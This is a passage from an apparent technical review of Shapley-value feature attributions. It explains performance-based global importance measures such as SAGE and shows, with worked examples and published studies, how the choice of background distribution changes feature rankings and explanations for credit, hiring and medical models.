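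Performance games need the true outcomes as well as the predictions. One example is the accuracy-based global value in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. With $f_y(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$, its sum rule is

$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[f_y(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[f_y(z)].$$

The first term is the accuracy of a model that picks each label at random according to its predicted probabilities. This is usually lower than the accuracy from always picking the most likely label. The second term is the accuracy that remains when the prediction comes from an unrelated case.

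This value escapes the zero result because the label stays with the explained input. When two cases have the same label, their two comparisons explain the same function and still cancel. When the labels differ, one comparison explains the probability of a positive label and the other the probability of a negative one, which reverses the sign a second time, so the two add up. With two classes, a share $\pi$ of positive cases and marginal fill-in, the accuracy-based value is therefore

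$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\Phi_i(f_1, D_1, D_0),$$

where $f_1$ is the predicted probability of a positive label, and $D_1$ and $D_0$ are the positive and negative cases. This is the signed value for a difference between two populations again, with the positive cases as foreground and the negative ones as background. The factor in front limits the total. In the census data used in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, the classes split 76 to 24, so even a perfect model would have only about 0.36 to share out.

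The formula also helps with a puzzle from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020). They built a small dataset whose variables can be read as disease severity, treatment intensity and death. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, but at any given severity, treatment slightly lowers the risk. With marginal fill-in, treatment gets a negative global value. Frye and colleagues object that this would wrongly suggest that the feature harms the model's performance. The number is misleading as a share of accuracy, but it makes sense as a comparison of those who died with those who survived, because those who died had more treatment and treatment lowers the model's predicted risk.

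SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), the method that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced, uses the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. If $f_S$ is the model's prediction averaged over the absent features, then

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\emptyset, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(x_S), y)\big].$$

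The shares add up to the loss from always predicting the mean, minus the loss of the full model. Each share is also the average of local Shapley values computed for the loss on each case, but Covert and colleagues found that calculating the shares this way took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations.

Loss-based importance measures whether a feature makes the predictions more accurate, while the mean absolute value measures only how far the feature moves them. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing data, the model's accuracy and the month's SAGE value both fell. Two versions of the loan example show the difference more clearly. Both use the population with the four kinds of applicant in equal numbers and measure loss by squared error. The outcome always equals the score in the first version, and in the second it has the same mean as the score but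 is unrelated to either feature.

| Summary | Job | Debt status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Share of the scores' variance | 2.375 | 1.125 | 3.5 |
| Loss-based, outcome equals score | 2.375 | 1.125 | 3.5 |
| Loss-based, outcome unrelated to features | −2.375 | −1.125 | −3.5 |

The first two rows depend only on the predictions, so they are the same whether the model is perfect or useless. With a useless model, the loss-based values are negative because the lender would do better to give everyone the average score.

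Covert and colleagues call the mean absolute value a heuristic. To test their own measure, they retrained models on several thousand subsets of features per dataset and checked whether each subset's total SAGE value correlated with the model's performance. The correlation was above 0.95 on three tabular datasets, 0.86 on gene data and 0.49 on images of handwritten digits. These were the highest or close to the highest correlations among the methods they tried. They didn't test mean absolute Shapley values, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse those would have done. Sarpong and Commey caution against selecting features by any global Shapley score, including SAGE, because the four Shapley properties don't guarantee that the top-ranked features form the best subset.

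## How can a different background reorder the features?

The effect is easiest to see in additive models, in which each feature makes its own contribution to the prediction and features don't interact:

$$f(x) = c + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d).$$

Switching feature $i$ from its baseline value to its value in the explained input changes the output by $g_i(x_i) - g_i(z_i)$, whichever other features have already switched. Every order gives the same credit, so this difference is the local value. Averaging over both populations gives

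$$\Phi_i(f,F,B) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}[g_i(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim B}[g_i(z_i)],$$

the feature's mean contribution in the foreground minus its mean contribution in the background. A feature therefore drops out when the two populations resemble each other on it, however heavily the model relies on it.

### The same total in the opposite order

Suppose an employer scores job applicants by giving 2 points for each year of experience and 3 points for each mark on a short test. The people it hired average 5 years and 4 marks, for a mean score of 22. The employer wants to know why they score higher than other applicants, and it can compare them with two groups, one that came straight from college and one that came from a rival firm.

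| Background | Mean experience | Mean test mark | Mean score | Share of experience | Share of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From college | 1 | 3 | 11 | 2 × (5 − 1) = 8 | 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 |
| From the rival firm | 4 | 1 | 11 | 2 × (5 − 4) = 2 | 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 |

The model, the foreground and the total of 11 points are the same in both rows, but the top feature changes with the background. It is experience against the college group and the test against the rival firm's group, because the hires stand out from each group mainly by that feature.

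In an additive model, one feature gets a larger signed share than another if its mean contribution minus the other's is larger in the foreground than in the background. Among the hires, experience contributes 10 points and the test 12, a difference of −2. The difference is −7 in the college group (2 minus 9) and 5 in the rival firm's group (8 minus 3). Since −2 is greater than −7 but less than 5, experience gets the larger share against the college group, and the test gets the larger share against the rival firm's group.

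Even if the two groups are pooled, the ranking may depend on how many files the employer happened to keep from each. If a share $q$ of the pooled background comes from the rival firm, experience gets $8 - 6q$ and the test gets $3 + 6q$. The test therefore ranks above experience once the rival firm's applicants make up more than five twelfths of the pool.

Other backgrounds with a mean score of 11 give more extreme results. Against a group with no experience and an average of 3⅔ marks, experience gets 10 points and the test gets 1. Against a group with 5.5 years of experience and no marks, experience gets −1 and the test gets 12.

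### Reordering the usual bar chart

For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$, the mean absolute Shapley value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big|\phi_i(x,B)\big| = |\beta_i|\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim F}\big|x_i - \mu_i\big|,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's mean in the background. This is the size of the coefficient times the average distance of the explained inputs from the background mean.

The averages alone no longer determine the result, so suppose half of the hires have 4 years of experience and half have 6, and that half scored 3 marks and half scored 5.

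| Background | Bar for experience | Bar for test |
|---|---|---|
| From college | 8 | 3 |
| From the rival firm | 2 | 9 |
| The hires themselves | 2 | 3 |

The first two rows match the signed shares because no hire falls below either background's mean on either feature, so nothing cancels. The bar chart therefore reverses its order too. In the third row, both signed shares would be zero, but the bars still measure how much the hires differ from one another.

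Dropping the signs limits how much a background can shrink a feature's bar. The average distance from a point is smallest when that point is the median, so a bar can't fall below the coefficient's size times the foreground's average distance from its own median. Here that minimum is 2 for experience and 3 for the test. There is no maximum, because the background mean can be arbitrarily far from the foreground.

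A varied foreground can also keep the ranking from changing. If half of the hires had no experience and half had 10 years, their average distance from the background mean would be 5 years for any mean between 0 and 10. Experience would have a bar of 10 in all three rows and always come first, even though its signed share would drop from 8 to 2 when the employer changed groups. The bar chart is most sensitive to the background when the explained inputs are similar to one another and lie to one side of it.

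The background affects a linear model's Shapley values only through its means, but when a feature's contribution is curved, the background's spread also affects them. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) makes the same point. In the earlier example of $f(x) = x^2$, baselines of −1 and 1 gave a different result from their mean of 0. Two backgrounds can therefore have the same mean for every feature and still produce different feature rankings.

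### When features interact

When features interact, the background also affects how Shapley values divide their joint effect. In the loan example, the score is $2a + b + 2ab$, where $a$ stands for a steady job and $b$ for being free of debt. Half of the foreground is at $(1,1)$ and half at $(1,0)$. Against a background with a quarter of applicants at $(0,0)$ and three quarters at $(0,1)$, the job has a global value of 3.25 and debt status has −0.5.

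If the foreground stays the same and the three quarters of the background at $(0,1)$ move to $(1,0)$, then most people in the background have a steady job, and none of them is free of debt.

| Explained input x | Baseline z | Share of pairs | Local value of a | Local value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (0,0) | 1/8 | 3 | 2 |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | 3/8 | 0 | 3 |
| (1,0) | (0,0) | 1/8 | 2 | 0 |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
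| Global value | | | 0.625 | 1.375 |

Debt status now ranks first. The order by mean absolute value also reverses, as the job falls from 3.25 to 0.625 and debt status rises from 1 to 1.375.

Part of the change comes from the additive terms. On their own, $2a$ and $b$ would give the job 2 and debt status −0.25 under the old background, and 0.5 each under the new one. The rest comes from the bonus term, $2ab$. It averages 1 point in the foreground and 0 in either background, so the two features' shares of it sum to 1 both times. The bonus tends to go to whichever feature the baselines lack. The job gets 1.25 of it and debt status gets −0.25 under the old background, and they get 0.125 and 0.875 under the new one.

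With only two features, comparing two means is enough to check the order. The difference between the features' global values equals $V(\{a\}) - V(\{b\})$, where $V(S)$ is the mean prediction when the features in $S$ come from the foreground and the rest from the background. Under the old background, these two means are 4.25 and 0.5. Under the new one, they are 2 and 2.75, so debt status moves ahead by 0.75.

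Merrick and Taly give an example in which the background alone determines how the features rank. A moving company's model recommends hiring an applicant only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The model treats the two features alike, and Merrick and Taly explain its recommendation for an applicant who has both. If the background gives equal weight to all four combinations, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.375. In the company's data, 10% of applicants have neither feature, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% have both. Against that background, lifting gets 0.45 and being male gets only 0.05, because 90% of the baselines are already male. A reader who took these values as a description of the model would wrongly conclude that sex has little effect on its recommendations.

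### What a change in the total reveals

Because the shares add up to a known total, part of the background's effect is predictable. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, states this as a lemma. For one explained input and two backgrounds,

$$\sum_i \phi_i(x,B_1) - \sum_i \phi_i(x,B_2) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim B_2}[f(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim B_1}[f(z)].$$

By efficiency, the Shapley values for an input $x$ sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean prediction over the background. Subtracting the sums for two backgrounds cancels $f(x)$ and leaves the difference between the backgrounds' mean predictions. Averaging over the foreground gives the same rule for signed global values. In the loan example, the totals are 2.75 and 2, and the backgrounds' mean scores are 0.75 and 1.5, so each pair differs by 0.75.

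The lemma is useful for checking calculations, but it doesn't show which features gain or lose. In the hiring example, both backgrounds have a mean score of 11, so the lemma correctly gives a difference of zero, yet the order of the features reverses. Two backgrounds with the same mean prediction are therefore not necessarily interchangeable. A large change in the total also doesn't imply a new ranking, since every share may grow roughly in proportion.

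Pliatsika also considers a student who got a B+, and argues that the feature contributions would change sign if this student were compared with students who got an F rather than an A+. Only the sum of the contributions is certain to change sign, because a feature on which the student falls below both groups can count against the student in both comparisons.

### Evidence from single predictions

Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity to the baseline among the common failure modes of attribution methods. Most demonstrations of it use a single explained input, so they can't show how much a ranking over a whole population would change.

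Besides clustering the baselines for the well-educated person with the low prediction, Merrick and Taly compared three backgrounds for their income model: the full data, a version that draws each feature separately from its own column, and a uniform distribution over all possible feature values. The last row of the table shows one of the clusters for comparison.

| Background | Mean prediction | Marital status | Capital gain | Education | Relationship | Age |
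|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Columns drawn separately | 0.19 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 0.82 | −0.03 | −0.79 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| One cluster (2.1% of the data) | 0.67 | −0.14 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

Marital status has the largest attribution against the full data, capital gain against the uniform background, and education against the cluster. But the two backgrounds that change the top feature are unusual. The person being explained has no capital gain, like more than 90% of people in the data, while nearly every baseline from the uniform distribution has some. The cluster contains about one person in fifty, and the method that produced it groups baselines by how their attributions differ. Drawing the columns separately changes the background less and leaves marital status first.

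The choice of background had little effect on the feature ranking in the same paper's bike-rental forecast. Merrick and Taly used the same three kinds of background, and temperature came first each time (with 47, 50 and 60 rentals) and humidity second (with 7, 9 and 12). The five attributions still added up to about a third more against the uniform background (81 rentals) than against the full data (60).

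Their third model predicts whether a borrower on the lending platform Lending Club will default. They assumed a cutoff that accepts 15% of applications and chose a high-income applicant whom the model rejected with a score of 0.28. They compared this applicant first with all applicants and then with only the accepted ones.

| Background | Mean prediction | Recently opened accounts | Address | Debt-to-income ratio | Credit score | Income |
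|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts remain the top feature. The total rises by 0.09, which equals the drop in the mean prediction, as the lemma requires. The three features that started at zero account for 0.07 of that rise. Sampling error doesn't explain the change, because the 95% confidence intervals are no wider than ±0.0007. So a new background can matter a good deal to the applicant even if the leading feature stays the same. With all applicants as the background, a list of the reasons for rejection would leave out credit score, income and debt ratio.

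*Do not explain without context* (2021) gives a credit example in which a variable's attribution changes sign with the background. The applicant had defaulted, but their prediction was close to the median. The variable for revolving credit use pushed the prediction up when the background was all applicants and down when it was past defaulters. When the background was customers who had repaid their loans, the explanation looked much like the one for all applicants. This is expected because attributions are linear in the background distribution and most applicants had repaid.

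Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, illustrate a similar reversal with a synthetic two-feature model. One feature seems to help a rejected applicant when the applicant is compared with the whole training set, but it is the main reason for the rejection when the comparison is with similar people whom the model accepted.

The most systematic comparison uses formulas instead of data. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) explained four functions of three features at the point $(1,1,1)$, using three distributions and a single baseline at zero. The table shows two of the functions, which are enough to see the pattern. One is linear, $-2x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 0.5x_3$, and the other is curved, $-2\sin x_1 + 1.5|x_2| + 0.125x_3^2$. Each cell lists the three features' Shapley values in order.

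| Background | Linear function | Curved function |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal, mean 0, variance 1 | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −1.68, 0.31, 0.00 |
| Single baseline at zero | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −1.68, 1.50, 0.12 |
| Narrow normal around the explained input | 0, 0, 0 | −0.05, 0.00, −0.01 |
| Correlated normal, conditional fill-in | −0.39, −0.03, 0.41 | −0.78, −0.48, −0.13 |

The first two backgrounds have the same means, so they give the same values for the linear function. For the curved function, the second feature's value is five times as large with the single baseline as with the distribution, because only the distribution has spread. The background in the third row is centered on the explained input, so there is almost no difference between the prediction and the background's average prediction to explain.

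Herren and colleagues conclude that these backgrounds are far from interchangeable, and the sizes of the values support this, but the leading feature is more stable. Across all four functions, the first feature has the largest value wherever any value is nonzero, except for the linear function under the correlated distribution, where the third feature leads by 0.41 to 0.39. That case also uses a different rule for filling in absent features. Under marginal fill-in, correlation within the background can't affect an additive function, so the whole change in the linear function comes from the fill-in rule.

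### Evidence from rankings over many inputs

Global feature rankings on real data have had less attention. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) ran one of the more direct tests in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in hospital from 21 variables, using intensive-care records of 44,918 patients, 8.8% of whom died. They then ranked the variables by mean absolute Shapley value twice, explaining the same patients against a background with 8.8% deaths and against one with 50%.

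The most and least important variables, such as blood urea nitrogen, age and oxygen saturation, stayed roughly where they were in the ranking. But anion gap, temperature, hemoglobin, creatinine and chloride fell, while heart rate, lactate, platelet count and three measures of blood pressure rose.

Linearity in the background also helps explain which variables can move here. If $B_1$ contains the patients who died and $B_0$ those who survived, raising the share of deaths from 8.8% to 50% changes each local value by

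$$0.412\,\big[\phi_i(x,B_1) - \phi_i(x,B_0)\big].$$

A variable's Shapley values therefore stay the same if it gets the same credit in comparisons with the dead as in comparisons with survivors. The values change most for the variables whose credit differs most between the two comparisons.

The size of the reordering is hard to judge from this study because Liu and colleagues list the variables that moved but give no rank correlation, and they compare only one background sample of each kind. The result also depends on the algorithm. The eleven changes come from DeepSHAP. When they repeated the comparison with Gradient SHAP, another approximation, they listed only four changes: anion gap, temperature and hemoglobin fell in the ranking, and lactate rose. These four are the most credible because they moved in the same direction under both algorithms.

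They also raised the share of deaths among the explained patients (the foreground) to 50%, keeping the balanced background. Eleven variables then moved in the ranking, and six of them reversed their earlier moves: heart rate and two of the blood pressure measures went back down, and temperature, creatinine and chloride went back up. So part of the first reordering came from a mismatch between the two populations. The formula for linear models would suggest this, since each bar depends on how far the foreground lies from the background mean.

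Withnell, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found a larger change in *XOmiVAE*, where they trained a neural network to recognize 33 types of tumor from the activity of 58,043 genes. They ranked the genes behind its breast cancer predictions by mean absolute Shapley value, first against random training samples and then against normal breast tissue. Only 25 genes were in the top 50 both times.

The additive formula probably explains why the lists differ. Most random training samples come from other organs, so a gene can rank highly just because breast tissue uses it. The top gene against that background, *SCGB2A2*, codes for a protein highly specific to breast tissue. Against normal breast tissue, genes that are equally active in healthy and cancerous breasts should drop out of the list, leaving those that distinguish the cancer. Withnell and colleagues found more genes from pathways linked to breast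 cancer progression in this second list. The two lists still share 25 of their 50 genes, whereas two random lists of 50 from this many genes would usually share none.

Chen and colleagues, who showed that a black baseline hides dark pixels, found a similar effect in health survey data. They used a neural network that predicts death within fifteen years and explained its predictions for men aged 62 to 75. Age and sex mattered a great deal when the background was the general population. With other older men as the background, sex no longer mattered, the Shapley values for age centered on zero, and the order of the remaining features changed. Physical activity became much more important for one 74-year-old man, because older people are less active than the general population, so his activity stood out more. Chen and colleagues show these results in plots and don't measure how much the ranking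 changed.

Several newer studies measure agreement between rankings, but they vary something other than the population in the background. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) replaced marginal fill-in with a form of conditional fill-in, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.47 and 0.82, depending on the dataset. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error*, a study of models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin, varies the explained group. A variant of the gene *VKORC1* has a mean absolute Shapley value of 8.11 across all patients but only 0.45 among the 74 Black patients, for whom age ranks first at 3.84.

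Neither Liu and colleagues nor Withnell and colleagues report how much their rankings would have changed with another random sample from the same population. The change could be large if the sample is small. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, rankings from different random backgrounds of 30 cases had an average correlation of only 0.59. The change in half of the gene list is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of the choice of population, although chance does not easily explain the change in biological pathways.

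## Is there a right background for a given question?

In the hiring example, experience ranked first against applicants from college, and the test ranked first against applicants from the rival firm. Both rankings are correct, so an employer who wants only one must choose which group to compare the hires with. Merrick and Taly argue that this choice is part of the question. On their view, Shapley values explain why the model made this prediction rather than the ones it made for the background.

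### Why this and not those?

When people explain a surprising outcome, they usually contrast it with a more normal one. Norm theory, from psychology, holds that an event brings to mind its ordinary alternatives, and that people judge the event against them. Merrick and Taly treat baselines as such norms and add that the norms must be relevant. To explain why grading software gave a paper a B+, they would compare it with papers that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all the papers. The full set includes papers that got a C or a D, and a student who wants a better grade gains little from learning what went wrong in those.

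Merrick and Taly propose a procedure called "formulate, approximate, explain". The user first formulates a contrastive question that picks out the baselines, such as "Why a B+ and not an A−?" The user then samples these baselines and approximates the local values against each one. Finally, the user summarizes the results with confidence intervals and checks whether values of opposite sign cancel out in the mean. Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the baselines consciously.

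Even a clear question can leave some choices open. Pliatsika uses the same B+ paper to distinguish two readings of "Why not an A−?" In the first, the output being explained is the grade, and the A− papers are the background that supplies the values of absent features. Any change in the grade counts. In the second, the output is whether the model awards an A−, so only changes into or out of the A− range count, wherever the substitute values come from.

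The Shapley properties can't replace the formulating step, because they hold for every background. Symmetry is a partial exception. One could insist on equal credit for two features that play the same role in the model and have the same value in the explained input. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that with random baselines, this requires a background that is symmetric in the two features. In the moving-company example, the uniform background meets this condition, but the company's own data don't. A background of real people would meet it only if it had exactly as many men who lift poorly as women who lift well. Applied strictly, the condition would rule out almost every real population, and it still wouldn't single out one background.

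*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) adds a fifth property to fill this gap. Each person has preferences over outcomes and beliefs about how likely they are, and the right background is the one whose attributions lead that person to the highest expected reward. Watson proves that the resulting values are the only ones with all five properties.

Watson's reward can favor a background for making the chosen option look more attractive, but evidence is valuable when it leads to better decisions on average. In one of Watson's examples, a model rates a young Black defendant as high-risk, and the defendant is deciding whether to sue its makers for racial bias. Suing is worth 5 if the model is biased and −1 if it isn't, so its expected value is $6p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of bias. Two backgrounds both lead to the decision to sue, and Watson prefers the one that makes bias look more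 probable because it raises the expected reward. By that standard, a background that exaggerated the bias would be better still.

### Single inputs and whole populations

In practice, analysts choose from a fairly short list of backgrounds. Each one fits a different question that a rejected loan applicant might ask.

| Background | Why did I not get... |
|---|---|
| All-zero input | the score of someone with 0 in every field? |
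| Mean input | the score of a made-up applicant with average values? |
| Training sample | a typical score? |
| Uniform distribution | the score of a random combination of values? |
| Matched peers | the scores of people of my age and sex? |
| Neighbors | the scores of the applicants most like me? |
| Accepted applicants | the scores of people the model accepted? |
| Counterfactuals | the scores of people like me whom it accepted? |
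| Point on the decision boundary | a score exactly at the cutoff? |
| Near-average predictions | the scores of people the model rates as average? |

The all-zero input is the easiest to build and needs no data. It makes sense where zero means that nothing is there, as with an empty piece of text. In a loan application, however, zero is often a code, as with the gender column discussed earlier. Sarpong and Commey also list references made for particular kinds of data, such as a blurred copy of an image or a paraphrase of a sentence.

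The mean input also needs only one model run per coalition, and it doesn't depend on where a column's zero lies. But the model's prediction for it can be far from the model's average prediction. Hentschel measured this distance for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. On a standardized scale, the distance from the network's average outputs was 2.13 for an all-black image, 0.83 for the mean image, and 0.27 for a random sample of 100 training images.

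Both of these inputs are attempts at a neutral reference. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) looks for neutrality in each substitute value instead. In Lu's example, a language model classifies the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To remove the word "plot", an algorithm has to replace it with another word, which may push the prediction further in the same direction. The model gives the phrase "plot is fun but vague" a 0.71 probability of being negative, and this rises to 0.82 when "script" replaces "plot". "Plot" then seems to make the review less negative. Lu argues that a good substitute should reveal nothing about the label, and reweights the substitutes by the model's uncertainty to approximate this. This is a sensible way to replace a missing word, but it still involves a comparison with the base rate, because that is where the prediction stays when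 a value reveals nothing about the label.

A training sample consists of real inputs, and when it is the background, a prediction's attributions add up to its difference from the average prediction. This suits a developer who wants to know what the model relies on, and Pliatsika suggests using the whole population for audits that look for systematic bias. But it can be useless to someone the model has just rejected. Watson trained a credit model with an average predicted chance of success of 0.70 and a cutoff of 0.74, and looked at 189 applicants whose predictions fell between the two. Each applicant's attributions add up to a positive number below 0.04. They explain why the applicant scored slightly above average, but the applicant presumably wants to know why they were turned down.

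Cluster centers don't correspond to a separate question, because they are used only to approximate the training sample and save time. Replacing each center with a medoid, the real case nearest the middle of its cluster, avoids made-up applicants. But the mean prediction over a few medoids can still differ from the mean over the full data.

A uniform distribution gives every possible value the same weight. This can reveal behavior that real data rarely trigger, and Watson notes that regulators may want to know how a deployed model handles unusual hypothetical cases. But it can let a rare feature dominate, as capital gains did in Merrick and Taly's income model. The result also depends on where someone sets the ends of the range. For example, doubling the largest capital gain counted as possible changes every baseline drawn from the distribution.

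### People like the applicant

A narrower background holds some features fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan rejection with a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age. These features then get zero attribution, and the whole difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline is attributed to features the applicant can act on, such as finishing high school.

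Watson tries this with an applicant called Ruth, whose predicted chance of 0.73 is just under the cutoff. The background is successful applicants who share Ruth's demographic characteristics. Loan length has an attribution of −0.115 on the log-odds scale, and Ruth asked for about twice the background's average length. The loan amount has an attribution of 0.061, even though it is also above average. Watson concludes that Ruth should ask for a shorter loan. That may be good advice, but the largest attribution is −0.168 for age, which would be zero if everyone in the background were Ruth's age. The matching must have been loose, and a reader who assumes it was exact would misread the result.

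Matching also hides the effect of features that an applicant may have good reason to ask about. If a model lowers people's scores because of their age, a background of people of the same age gives age a value of zero for everyone. Such a background is fine for advice on what to change, but wrong for someone who suspects discrimination.

Neighbors match the explained input approximately on all features. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, start from an ordinary background and give each baseline $z$ a weight of

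$$\exp\!\big(-D(x_{\bar S}, z_{\bar S})^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is a distance over the absent features and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall off. Their motivating example is a model that returns $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2 = 2$, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ crosses zero. Ordinary Shapley values give $x_1$ the same credit at 0.1 as at 3, because only its sign matters. With neighbors as the background, the credit shrinks as $x_1$ moves away from zero, since fewer and fewer neighbors lie on the other side.

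The choice of background can also change the sign of the attributions' sum. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe an input whose prediction is above the population average but below the predictions for all nearby inputs. Its attributions add up to a positive number when the background is the population and a negative one when it is the neighbors. Both explanations are accurate, and a patient with this profile might want to see both.

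The main drawback is that the analyst has to choose a bandwidth. The values approach the ordinary ones as it grows and all go to zero as it shrinks. In between, the estimates become noisy where data are sparse. The analyst also has to choose a distance measure. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the values over a range of bandwidths, which needs no extra model runs because only the weights change. A less obvious problem is that the weights depend on which features are absent, so the result is not an average over one fixed background, and a feature the model ignores can get some credit if it is correlated with one the model uses.

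### Accepted applicants and counterfactuals

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what separates them from people who were accepted. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend using accepted applicants as the background, which leaves out comparisons with other rejected applicants. Albini and colleagues distinguish between a background of people whose recorded outcome was different, such as those who repaid their loans, and one of people for whom the model predicts a different outcome. The second fits a question about the model's decision better, because the model would have rejected some of the people who repaid.

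Accepted applicants may be very different from the person asking. Albini and colleagues point out that many have far better scores than they needed, and that others have similar scores but very different circumstances. For example, a renter with a new bank account learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have banked for decades.

Counterfactual SHAP uses counterfactuals as the background. These are inputs close to the explained one that lead to the opposite decision, and any algorithm that generates them can supply them. The experiments used the 100 training cases nearest to the explained input among those with the opposite prediction, measuring distance by percentile rank. The method also reports whether the counterfactuals have higher or lower values on average for each feature, since a Shapley value alone doesn't tell an applicant whether to raise or lower a feature.

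The experiments testing Counterfactual SHAP simulated applicants who act on their explanations. Each applicant changes only the top few features, in the direction given, until the model accepts. The size of the change is measured as the total shift in percentile ranks. The score is the percentage of applicants who need a smaller change with Counterfactual SHAP than with a competing method, minus the percentage who need a larger one. The simulation covered up to 4,000 rejected cases in each of three datasets. The strongest competing method used everyone with the opposite prediction as the background.

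| Number of features changed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit lines | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club loans | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine quality | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

Albini and colleagues report that their method beats the alternatives on all three datasets. That holds when applicants change two or more features, but the method loses on both credit datasets when they change only one. The number of counterfactuals also matters. With a single counterfactual, the score for home-equity credit lines falls to −31.7 when applicants change five features.

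It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the background. Counterfactual SHAP also worked out directions for each applicant, while the rival methods used one direction per feature for everyone, based on that feature's correlation with the outcome. On the wine data, with 1,000 counterfactuals, the background contains more than a quarter of the training set and should resemble the rival's, yet the score is −37.0. The different directions probably account for much of that gap and may account for some of the gains too. A fairer test would use the same directions for both methods.

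Counterfactuals also change what a global value means. The definition draws explained inputs and baselines independently, but here each applicant has a separate background. The averages still sum to the mean prediction minus the mean across all these backgrounds, but applicants are no longer all compared with the same group. Albini and colleagues note that when baselines are chosen by their predictions, as accepted applicants also are, changing the model changes the background, so the values for a sum of two models generally no longer equal the sum of the values for each.

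Another option is to put the baseline on the decision boundary, so that the attributions add up to the applicant's distance from the cutoff. Hentschel describes a 2021 method by Izzo, Lipani, Okhrati and Medda that searches a line of candidate inputs, indexed by a single quantile, for one on the boundary. It assumes that the prediction rises or falls steadily with each feature. The attributions' total has a clear meaning, but the baseline is synthetic and may lie far from any real case. With more than two classes, there are also several boundaries, so "Why a 5 and not a 9?" and "Why a 5 and not a 4?" need different baselines.

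### Hentschel's neutral background

In a July 2026 working paper, Hentschel asks why a prediction differs from the model's average prediction, $f_0$, and argues that the natural background is the set of observed cases whose predictions are already average. This background combines a meaningful reference prediction with real inputs.

1. Run the model on the training data and take the mean prediction as $f_0$.
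2. Select the $m$ cases with predictions closest to $f_0$.
3. Slide this window up or down the list of predictions until the mean prediction of the $m$ cases in it is as close to $f_0$ as possible.
4. Use these $m$ cases, equally weighted, as the background.

The procedure is deterministic, so two analysts with the same model and data get the same background. By efficiency, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f_0$, apart from any small gap left by the third step. The full training set gives the same total, but the model's predictions for many of its points may be far from $f_0$.

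Hentschel illustrates the proposal with the function

$$f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $(x_1 - 1)^2$ is 2 and the average of $x_2$ is 0, so $f_0 = 2$. The mean input, $(0, 0)$, has a prediction of only 1. Neutral cases lie on the curve $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2 = 2$. A case with a typical $x_1$ near 0 needs an $x_2$ near 1 to reach it, so neutral cases tend to have above-average values of $x_2$.

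The function is additive, so the local values are

$$\phi_1 = (x_1 - 1)^2 - \mathbb{E}_B[(z_1 - 1)^2], \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - \mathbb{E}_B[z_2].$$

Hentschel averaged these over explained inputs from the population, using five backgrounds. The synthetic neutral point, which follows the method of Izzo and colleagues, is about 1.62 on both features. Only about 5% of cases exceed that value on either feature. The simulated neutral background consists of generated cases with a prediction of 2.

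| Background | Mean prediction | Signed value of x₁ | Signed value of x₂ | Mean absolute value of x₁ | Mean absolute value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic neutral point | 2.00 | 1.68 | −1.62 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Random sample of 100 | 2.17 | −0.15 | 0.04 | 1.87 | 0.80 |
| Simulated neutral cases | 2.00 | 0.60 | −0.53 | 1.71 | 0.91 |
| Observed neutral cases | 2.00 | 0.62 | −0.56 | 1.71 | 0.92 |

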